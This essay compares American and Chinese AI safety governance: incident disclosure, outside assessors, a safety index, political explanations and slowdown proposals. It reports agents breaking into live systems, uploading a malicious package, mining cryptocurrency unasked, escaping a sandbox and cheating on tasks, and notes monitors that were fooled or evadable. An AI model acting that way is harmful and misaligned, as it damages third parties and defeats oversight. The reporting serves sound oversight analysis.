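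The disclosure was voluntary, but outside researchers, a foreign prime minister and the press had done much to bring it about. No American authority appears to have ordered OpenAI to stop running the agents.

### How Anthropic found its break-ins

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 past test runs and discovered three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations. All three happened during hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

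The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was about to investigate the first three. The intrusion into a real system had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it only because METR was going to investigate. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It says it has notified everyone affected.

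In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and found the models misaligned in two ways. Their reasoning was biased, disregarding or misreading evidence that they were on the real internet. They were also reckless, continuing the task even when that could cause harm.

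In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model at different points in the transcript and changed what it saw. When they strengthened the hints that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

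Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped as soon as it worked out that its target was real. But it carried on in most reruns, so the restraint may have been luck.

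Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task, and none of these incidents shows a model trying to escape from its developer. But the problem is not solved. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

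Anthropic's assessment of its own product deserves some suspicion, but it is more credible than most such assessments because the second finding was worse for the company than the first. METR's inquiry should provide a check. It was initially planned to run for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block dangerous actions as they happen did well, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had reasoned that everything was simulated, and reading that reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. The result matters as much for Beijing's plans as for California's, because anyone who builds the "technical monitoring" in China's October guidelines will have to deal with the same weakness.

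According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

### Outside assessors and the promised audit

Both companies have since given outsiders access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

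OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms are better than earlier ones because the developer has only a narrow right to redact, which leaves the assessor much freer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their strongest internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then wrote each developer a private report, and non-public facts could appear in the public version only with that developer's approval.

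Outside access has already led OpenAI to monitor all reinforcement learning runs for its strongest models. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used in July to watch its internal agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid it and learned that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). The public learned of these gaps on 22 October, three months after the date the findings applied to.

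METR asked whether the controls were good enough, which is more than the White House accord requires. The accord's auditor need only check that a company's controls work as the company intended.

In other respects the arrangements fall well short of an audit. An auditor normally measures a company against a standard that somebody else wrote and gives an opinion that has consequences. METR can publish criticism, but it can't order a laboratory to fix anything. A bank examiner works for a government that can order fixes, and the bank doesn't edit the findings. The companies also choose their assessors and can end their access, which gives even a scrupulous assessor a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR is now at both companies, so much of the scrutiny depends on one small organisation.

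These arrangements cover only two of the accord's six signatories. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December all six agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the month. They have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they are supposed to check. The dates are voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing an audit. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, noted that nobody had yet fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls should cover.

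OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore met part of the promise early. The scrutiny was real, but it followed no common standard and nobody could enforce the findings. Some members of Congress want to add a common standard and enforcement. A draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, while two rival bills would rely on independent verification organisations, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

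### What Chinese laboratories and officials have reported

One of the best-known Chinese incidents also came to light because the developers wrote about it. In a technical paper on how they built ROME, an experimental agent, researchers affiliated with Alibaba disclosed that it had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. The case drew wide attention in March 2026. According to the team, a firewall alert about the training servers led to the discovery, and the researchers first took it for an ordinary security breach. It is unclear whether they also told a regulator.

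In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed its testing sandbox, according to The Straits Times. Foreign testers can run an open-weight model like K3 without its developer's help. But Moonshot can't see what K3 does on other people's machines, so it can't report most incidents there.

Chinese institutions test for these dangers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework with two kinds of threshold. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed or deployed further. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory then applied the framework to recent models across seven risks, including hacking, deception and self-replication.

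No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication, but none did for hacking. The tests covered models from mid-2025, and after the break-ins of 2026, repeating the hacking tests would probably give different results. Concordia has also run a public platform since late 2025 that compares Chinese and foreign models on several of the same risks. This is serious work, but it mostly covers what finished models can do and reveals little about what agents do inside DeepSeek or Moonshot.

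A group of Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. The association is China's closest counterpart to the British institute. It is a network without regulatory powers, and much of its visible role has been to represent China in talks with foreign experts.

China has the beginnings of an emergency system on paper. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia, noted in Time in 2025 that the national emergency response plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. The May 2026 guidelines on agents list "operational loss of control" as a risk and tell developers to get better at recovering from it. Beijing has not proposed resident monitors like METR's at Anthropic. It is unclear how much of the monitoring and warning system already operates.

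China's deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents is four hours, whereas Canberra waited more than two months in the Medicare case. But Chinese companies report to officials, who don't have to publish what they receive. If they don't, the public can't tell whether a company reported an escaped agent within the hour or told nobody.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that had welcomed a White House rethink in May, publishes the best-known comparison of safety practice across countries. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers 37 indicators in six areas, from tests of dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected mostly public evidence and sent each company a 35-question survey.

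Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, then graded the companies in the areas each expert knew best. A company's grade in each area was the average of the experts' grades, and its overall grade was the average across areas, on the American scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is zero.

| Company | Home | Overall | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
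|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C (2.01) | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | C- | D | No |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | D- | D- | No |
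| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | D- | No |

The four highest-scoring companies are American, but nationality doesn't explain the whole ranking, since xAI, also American, scored below two Chinese firms. The institute concluded that inadequate safety was a global problem. The nine companies it scored did not include Moonshot.

Like the scores for the companies' 2023 pledges, these grades can be criticized for rewarding disclosure. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice and can't verify what companies claim. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

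The grades support the objection. The current harms grade relies mainly on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run without a company's cooperation. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba each got a C- in that area, just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta. Both Chinese companies got an F in risk assessment, where reviewers relied on what companies had revealed about their own tests. Some of that gap may reflect weak testing, but a good part of it could reflect how little the two companies disclosed.

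The institute's evidence also stops at 3 June, before most of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the following months. The institute named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment, and an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal that same month.

The institute tried to be fair to the Chinese firms by briefing the reviewers on Chinese regulation, so that they would not judge every company by the American habit of publishing voluntary policies. The reviewers still criticized Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for having no published safety framework, and they called complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy against extreme risks. Beijing could answer that companies are supposed to follow the regulator. That answer is reasonable for the risks the regulator tests for, which so far are mostly about content.

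### Why counting incidents misleads

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how much a company runs its agents, how often they misbehave, what share of the misbehaviour anyone notices and what share of that the company publishes. Suppose one laboratory has 100 incidents, notices 60 and publishes 48, while another has 300, notices 60 and publishes three. Judged by published incidents, the first would look 16 times worse, even though the second had three times as many incidents.

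METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how strong this effect can be. Of its 24 cases, all from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen came from the system card for a single model. These counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that Google's never do.

The same reasoning applies between countries. American developers run very large numbers of powerful agents, search their records, and face reporters, litigants and members of Congress who ask what they found. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, so they may well run fewer agents and have fewer incidents. They may also search less thoroughly, report privately, or be reluctant to admit problems to a regulator that can suspend their services. There isn't enough public information to tell these explanations apart.

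This only partly excuses the American companies. The break-ins were real, monitoring missed some of them for months, and people outside the companies often learned of them late. That is good evidence that control at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate, but not that it was worse than at Alibaba or Moonshot.

### What a fair comparison would take

Rates would be more useful than counts, and Anthropic has published almost enough to calculate one. Its first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched, or about one in 23,500. That figure covers only hacking exercises in which the models might have reached the internet, and the search missed the January case. A Chinese developer could still calculate the same kind of rate from its own records.

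Investigators would also need the records behind each case. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and make them available on request. Someone outside the company could then use these records to judge whether an American "misalignment" case and a Chinese "security" case were the same kind of event.

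It would help to know how well each company detects violations by its models. Testers could stage harmless violations inside the company and count how many its monitors catch, much as METR and Redwood probed OpenAI's system. If a company caught 90% of staged violations and reported few real ones, that would be some reason to trust it. Reporting no violations should not be enough on its own, whether the company is Chinese or American.

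Running identical tests on both countries' models is the easiest part, and it has already begun. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the American security company Gray Swan, has results for 78 models. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios.

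*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst on the tracker. This reflects badly on China's developers because they make the strongest open-weight models, but it doesn't show whether nationality or openness explains the poor results. Comparing Chinese open-weight models with American open-weight models of similar ability would separate the two. Gray Swan also has a tie to OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, because its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Tests by a body that both governments accepted would carry more weight, but they still wouldn't measure how well each company monitors its models.

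## Whether political systems or strategic aims explain the difference

American developers publish incidents that no law requires them to publish, while Chinese developers report incidents to officials, who may not make them public. One explanation for such differences is the political system, meaning who can make rules and who can object to them. Another is strategic position, meaning which country is ahead, what each one lacks, and what its leaders therefore want from AI.

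The United States and China differ in both their political systems and their strategic aims, so comparing them directly can't settle which matters more. Comparing each country's policies over time is more useful, because policy sometimes changed while the institutions or the strategic position stayed roughly the same.

### How a Party priority becomes policy

In China the Party leadership names a priority, and ministries, provinces and cities compete to carry it out. Local programmes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people, are an example. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, traces them to a 2018 Politburo session where Xi urged scientists to explore the frontier of AI. The city of Beijing backed an AGI institute in 2020. Inner Mongolia held a general AI contest in December 2023 that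 drew more than 120 companies, and days later Anhui co-hosted one that drew more than 300 teams. Some winners could get multimillion-dollar subsidies if they brought their projects to the province.

Competition of this kind gets things built quickly, but some of them aren't needed. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the waste in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of short expert essays on China's new five-year plan. Local governments raced to build data centres to meet their targets, often without regard for demand or grid capacity. Central planners stepped in and called for "orderly construction". Chinese courts answer to the Party, and newspapers don't campaign against a national priority, so outsiders had little chance of stopping the waste earlier.

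The same incentives affect safety. Officials can count data centres, contest entries and agents in use, but they can't count the model escapes they prevent. Executives also have reason to keep quiet. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech, and within two weeks they had halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group. Halter notes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) that Chinese technology bosses stayed discreet in September while their American counterparts called for a slowdown, but the Chinese bosses' silence is weak evidence of what they think.

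Halter's commentary also argues that the Party worries most about AI loosening its hold on politics. That motive would help explain why "controllable" covers content and companies as well as machines, and it would remain even if China took the technological lead.

But the political system doesn't explain everything China has left undone. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in the same DigiChina collection that a hierarchical government can quickly align legislation, permits and local trials once it decides that a sector is strategic. She notes that robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, while American authorities have allowed commercial services in only six. A government that can move this fast could probably require every frontier developer to test for hacking and self-replication before release, but Beijing has so far chosen not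 to.

### Where American rules get stuck

The US Constitution divides power among the president, Congress, the courts and the states. The president directs federal agencies but needs Congress to pass a new statute. Courts can strike down what either does, and states can pass their own laws unless a federal law overrides them. Blocking a federal rule is therefore much easier than making one, and a company that dislikes a bill has several chances to stop it.

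AI companies and investors spent heavily on those chances in 2026, partly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

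The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending may have helped defeat him without doing much for the policy its donors wanted.

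Lobbying helps explain why federal rules stall, but the industry is divided, with Anthropic and OpenAI's president spending money to get opposite results.

### What public worry changed

Voters are the most obvious check that the United States has and China lacks. In a late September survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI.

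Trump resists a slowdown mainly because China might gain an advantage. The public gives more weight to keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure such control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

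Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found even broader support for rules. Of those surveyed, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, who are largely in charge of safety under the White House accord. However, respondents gave up nothing by approving of a rule in a survey, and the question did not mention China.

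The summer's break-ins may not have caused this mood. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed what their agents had done. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents.

The polls also differ on which party stood to gain. Among registered voters, Democrats led Republicans by 42% to 29% on handling AI in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). AP-NORC found the parties almost level, at 23% and 21%, with 39% trusting neither. Question wording probably explains much of the gap, since Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when people volunteered it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 71% of voters said they favoured candidates who supported stricter guardrails.

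On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, flipping at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters also opposed data centres in all but one of 41 local ballot measures. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled their mayor and two commissioners for supporting a data centre that Meta plans to build there.

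An NBC News exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two, so the figure includes voters angry about electricity bills as well as those afraid of losing control of AI. Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Voters also cared about health care and the cost of living, and Democrats led on both.

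Public worry still had effects. The approaching election helped create the pressure that produced the White House accord, and its result gave Democrats control of congressional committees from January. They plan bills that would require independent testing of advanced models and clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Committee chairs will also be able to compel executives to testify. By early December, however, none of this had imposed a new federal safety duty on a frontier developer.

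Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. On the morning after the election, Hashim counted as many as 56 seats for Democrats in the Senate and 261 in the House. With those numbers, a united Democratic party would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a tactic for delaying bills. To override a veto, it would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

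In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a chance to get a light-touch law. Hashim predicts a much stronger law in the first few months of 2027, with compulsory testing and official approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump may sign it because Trump hates losing. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters (republished in Claims Journal) that Democrats could also attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year.

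Londono has the better argument about the votes, since 11 Republican senators would be hard to find. Hashim's forecast depends on Trump changing his mind, and Trump's AI policy did change twice in 2026. In either case, the American system is designed so that a large majority of the public can want a rule for months without getting it.

### The lead, the chips and the 70% target

The strategic explanation starts from the gap between the best American and Chinese models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that, on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (16 October 2026).

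Both figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American. Neither figure covers models that a laboratory has built but not released. Epoch AI's figure also predates K3.1 Pro by a week, so the larger gap in cybersecurity may partly reflect its earlier date. Repeating the comparison with K3.1 Pro would raise a different problem, because Moonshot removed hacking material from that model's training.

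A country that is slightly behind in AI and short of advanced chips has good reasons to compete on something other than building the largest model. Beijing's AI Plus plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, sets targets for how widely AI is used. It aims for uptake of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

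It's unclear what the 70% is a share of. The plan's examples of smart devices include connected cars, phones, computers, robots, home appliances and wearables, so China could get a long way towards the target just by replacing its phones. Reaching the target would be poor evidence that factories or hospitals had changed how they work.

The plan's other measures suit a country in second place. Officials are to support Chinese AI chips, pool computing power across the country and encourage open-source development, for example by counting students' contributions towards their degrees. In the DigiChina collection, Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management describes the financial incentives behind such goals. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when officials compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres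 that use Chinese-made AI processors. Sun argues that when computing power is scarce, giving a model away and competing on efficiency is a rational strategy that also happens to serve the state.

Diffusion (getting a technology into wide use) could also help explain what China regulates. If officials want agents in phones and hospitals, they have a reason to care about labelling, consumer complaints and who authorised a purchase. But the political explanation predicts much the same rules, because a Party worried about public opinion would also begin with products the public uses.

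Writers disagree on whether Beijing's aims differ from Washington's. Johnson argues that China is pursuing both AGI and diffusion and sees each as helping the other. The writer Johanna Costigan sees more restraint, because the five-year plan mentions only exploring paths towards general-purpose AI and the government's annual work report doesn't mention AGI. Johnson's evidence on local institutes and subsidies is good, but the article is less convincing when it calls the AI Plus targets "AGI-linked", because phones and agents can spread widely without anyone building AGI.

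Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, found "striking similarities" between the five-year plan and Trump's AI Action Plan. In both, officials treat AI as crucial to competition between states, want to speed up its development and use, and favour open-source models despite the safety risks. Chorzempa thinks the two plans differ most over the role of the state. If that's right, different aims can't explain much, and the explanation has to be the countries' political systems or their different starting positions.

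Open-weight models offer a small test of the second possibility, because they are the one part of the field where the United States trails China. Raschka calculates that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, which puts it about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Chorzempa, the American plan mentions the "geostrategic value" of having open models that can compete with China's. So American officials want to spread open models here, much as Beijing does.

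### Binding law to limit a rival's access

The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures, but it uses binding rules to restrict China's access to chips. American export controls had stopped companies from shipping the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese laboratories could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them. To address this gap, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

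*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses the access entirely. Officials may grant some licences, so Moonshot may keep some access. The estimate suggests that Moonshot depends heavily on chips it doesn't own.

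Slower releases would let Moonshot fall further behind the American frontier between models. Suppose that each new model arrives three months behind the frontier and that the company releases nothing until the next one. The lag would grow to nine months before the next release if models came out every six months, and to 15 months if they came out every year. Smaller upgrades in between, such as K3.1 Pro, would reduce both figures.

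As a safety measure, the rule is blunt. It would slow a careful Chinese developer as much as a reckless one, and it imposes no requirements on American developers. Along with the June letter that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, it suggests that American officials are willing to impose binding rules on AI when the purpose is to limit a rival's access, which favours the strategic explanation.

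American institutions also help explain the difference. The Commerce Department can restrict chip exports under a 2018 export control law without a new vote in Congress. A general duty to test frontier models would probably need a new statute, which opponents would have many chances to obstruct. Biden avoided this in 2023 by relying on the Defense Production Act, another national security law. A president who wants to bind AI companies quickly will usually use national security powers, and rules made under them tend to focus on foreign rivals. Washington's apparent strategic preference may therefore partly reflect which legal powers are easiest to use.

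### One constitution, two presidents

In 2023 Biden required frontier developers to report their test results to the government, and Trump ended the requirement less than 15 months later under the same Constitution. If American institutions naturally produced self-governance, they should not have produced compulsory reporting.

Political institutions determine how long a policy lasts, since an executive order is easier to cancel than a statute. The political explanation therefore accounts for why American policy is unstable, but not for the direction in which it changes.

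The repeal is equally hard to explain by which country is ahead. The United States led in October 2023 and still led in January 2025. DeepSeek released R1, the model that persuaded many Americans that China was close behind, on 20 January 2025, the day of the repeal. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, so R1 can't have caused it. The party in the White House had changed, and with it the view of what keeping a lead requires. Biden's officials thought the United States could stay ahead while requiring test results to be reported, whereas Trump's thought such rules got in the way.

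Chip policy changed less between the two presidents. Biden introduced sweeping controls on sales to China in October 2022, and Trump has kept the basic approach and now extended it to rented computing power. He has also made exceptions, such as in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips in China. As of 3 December 2026, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Strategic position seems to explain US policy on China's access to computing power fairly well, but the party in power is a better guide to safety rules at home.

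### States that answer to the same voters

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but the federal government has not. Strategic position can't explain that difference, because the states and the federal government face the same competition from China. Governors aren't responsible for keeping the country ahead of China and will get little credit for it, but they do answer to voters who are worried about AI. Federalism lets them act on that worry without waiting for the president.

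The content of the state laws fits the political explanation too. Companies that fail to prevent a law can still try to influence its content, and New York's governor removed the proposed ban on unreasonably risky releases before signing the bill. California also has an economic interest in the laboratories based there, which may be one reason its law lets officials fine a developer but not block a model.

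Chinese local governments also pass AI laws. Shenzhen and Shanghai each passed one in 2022, and both called them regulations for promoting the AI industry. Chinese cities can experiment where the central government has left room, but their leaders' careers depend on higher Party officials, so they have little to gain from being stricter than the central government about a national priority. Competition among local governments in China therefore mostly leads them to promote AI more, whereas American states can compete with the federal government.

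### One leader, looser and tighter rules

China's AI rules loosened and then tightened between 2023 and 2026, while Xi stayed in charge and the institutions beneath him changed little. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that would have made companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and collect users' real identities. The final version, published in July, required companies to take effective steps to improve their data, dropped the clause on identities and exempted research that stayed inside the company.

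Plans for a general AI law went through a similar cycle. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but the August 2025 AI Plus plan referred only to "legislative work related to the healthy development of AI". In 2026 the government called for faster work on a law again. Between September 2025 and October 2026 it also brought in the narrower measures on labels, companion chatbots, agents and exports.

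The timing fits the strategic explanation. In the spring of 2023, Chinese companies had no strong competitor to ChatGPT and had recently lost access to the best American chips, so strict rules might have left them further behind. By 2026 their models were close to the frontier. Officials could regulate them with less risk of holding them back, and had technology worth protecting. The October export controls apply to any model among the world's ten most capable, and would have been of little use to China in 2023.

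Zhang argues instead that Chinese regulators often practise "trigger-based regulation", a term the five-year plan also uses. They let a technology develop and step in quickly once its problems become highly visible and politically important. Zhang acknowledges that the resulting swings can frighten investors, as the crackdown on internet companies did a few years ago. On this reading, China was lenient in 2023 because few people there were using generative AI, and it tightened as chatbots, faked videos and agents spread.

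These readings can be told apart by which rules changed. If catching up alone explained the changes, China should have tightened its rules generally as its models improved. If regulators respond to visible trouble, each new rule should follow its own problem. The rules on labels and companion chatbots fit Zhang's account better, since faked videos and emotional dependence are problems whether or not China is near the frontier. The export controls fit the strategic account. China's political system made all these changes easier, because no opposition party or independent court could delay them, but the government could have tightened the rules just as easily in 2023.

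### What would separate the explanations

The explanations would predict different policies if China took a clear lead in the most capable models and both governments recognised it. If a country's position in the race matters most, the two countries would partly swap policies. Beijing would stop its best developers from publishing their weights and relax pre-launch checks to avoid slowing them down. Washington would promote open-weight models and rapid adoption, and would care less about denying others technology they already had. If political systems matter most, Chinese companies would still need approval before launch, officials would still publish little about incidents, and American states, courts and voters would still push policy in conflicting directions.

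Under the strategic explanation, it isn't clear how a lead should change a government's policy. American officials treat their lead as a reason to leave developers free, while Chinese officials seem to have treated catching up as a reason to regulate more. If China took the lead and tightened its safety rules further, a supporter of the explanation could say that a leading country has room to be cautious. If China loosened them, the same supporter could say that a leading country has to protect its speed. The explanation is worth testing only if its supporters choose one of these predictions in advance. The future of Chinese open-weight releases is a better test than safety rules, because a government guarding a lead would have an obvious reason to stop the release of its best models. Even then, a ban would show only that a country's position affects its export policy, which the American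 chip rules already suggest.

Two events that could happen sooner would also help distinguish the explanations. If Trump signed a law requiring frontier models to pass safety tests while the American lead over China stayed at about three months, voters and Congress would have changed the policy without a change in the country's strategic position. A successful veto would be less informative, because either a president's worry about China or a constitution that makes laws hard to pass could explain it.

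The other event could follow from the November chip rule. If the rule left Moonshot and its rivals a year or more behind, and Beijing then relaxed its requirements for frontier developers as it did in 2023, strategic position would have changed Chinese policy twice under the same leader and institutions. If Beijing kept tightening those requirements instead, the Party's concern for control would be the better explanation.

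## Whether rivalry rules out slowing down or agreeing on limits

The United States and China manage frontier AI differently, but both want it to advance. Some researchers and executives think this shared aim is the real danger, and that the two countries should jointly slow or cap frontier development.

### The case for slowing down together

The best-known advocate of a slowdown is Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who called for one in September 2026. His company has warned in particular about AI that helps design its own successors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that a system that keeps rewriting its own algorithms could end up with a design its operators can't read, leaving them struggling to monitor or influence it. A company that waited for proof of this danger might get it only after building such a system.

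Anthropic doesn't propose to stop by itself. According to a summary by a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, the company reasons that a laboratory that halted alone would fall behind its competitors without achieving its broader safety aims. A meaningful pause would therefore require several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to check that the others had stopped. The Fudan centre infers that both the United States and China would have to take part.

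Until that happens, Anthropic keeps building. It also wants binding audits of frontier models and describes AI as a strategic weapon of nation states, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The article discusses Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

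The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wants much more drastic measures. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its technical governance team have drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development could continue without risking human extinction, misuse or geopolitical instability. People could keep using today's safe applications.

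MIRI's draft agreement caps a training run at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. OpenAI probably used about 20 times the cap to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The agreement would therefore limit new models to a scale the industry passed years ago, whereas the kind of slowdown Amodei wants would still lead to stronger models, but later.

They also differ over what a country should do if its rival refuses. Anthropic goes on competing, which makes sense if it matters who builds superintelligence first. MIRI's staff think it hardly matters, because nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence and the country that built one would be in as much danger as its rival.

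### The replies from Washington and Beijing

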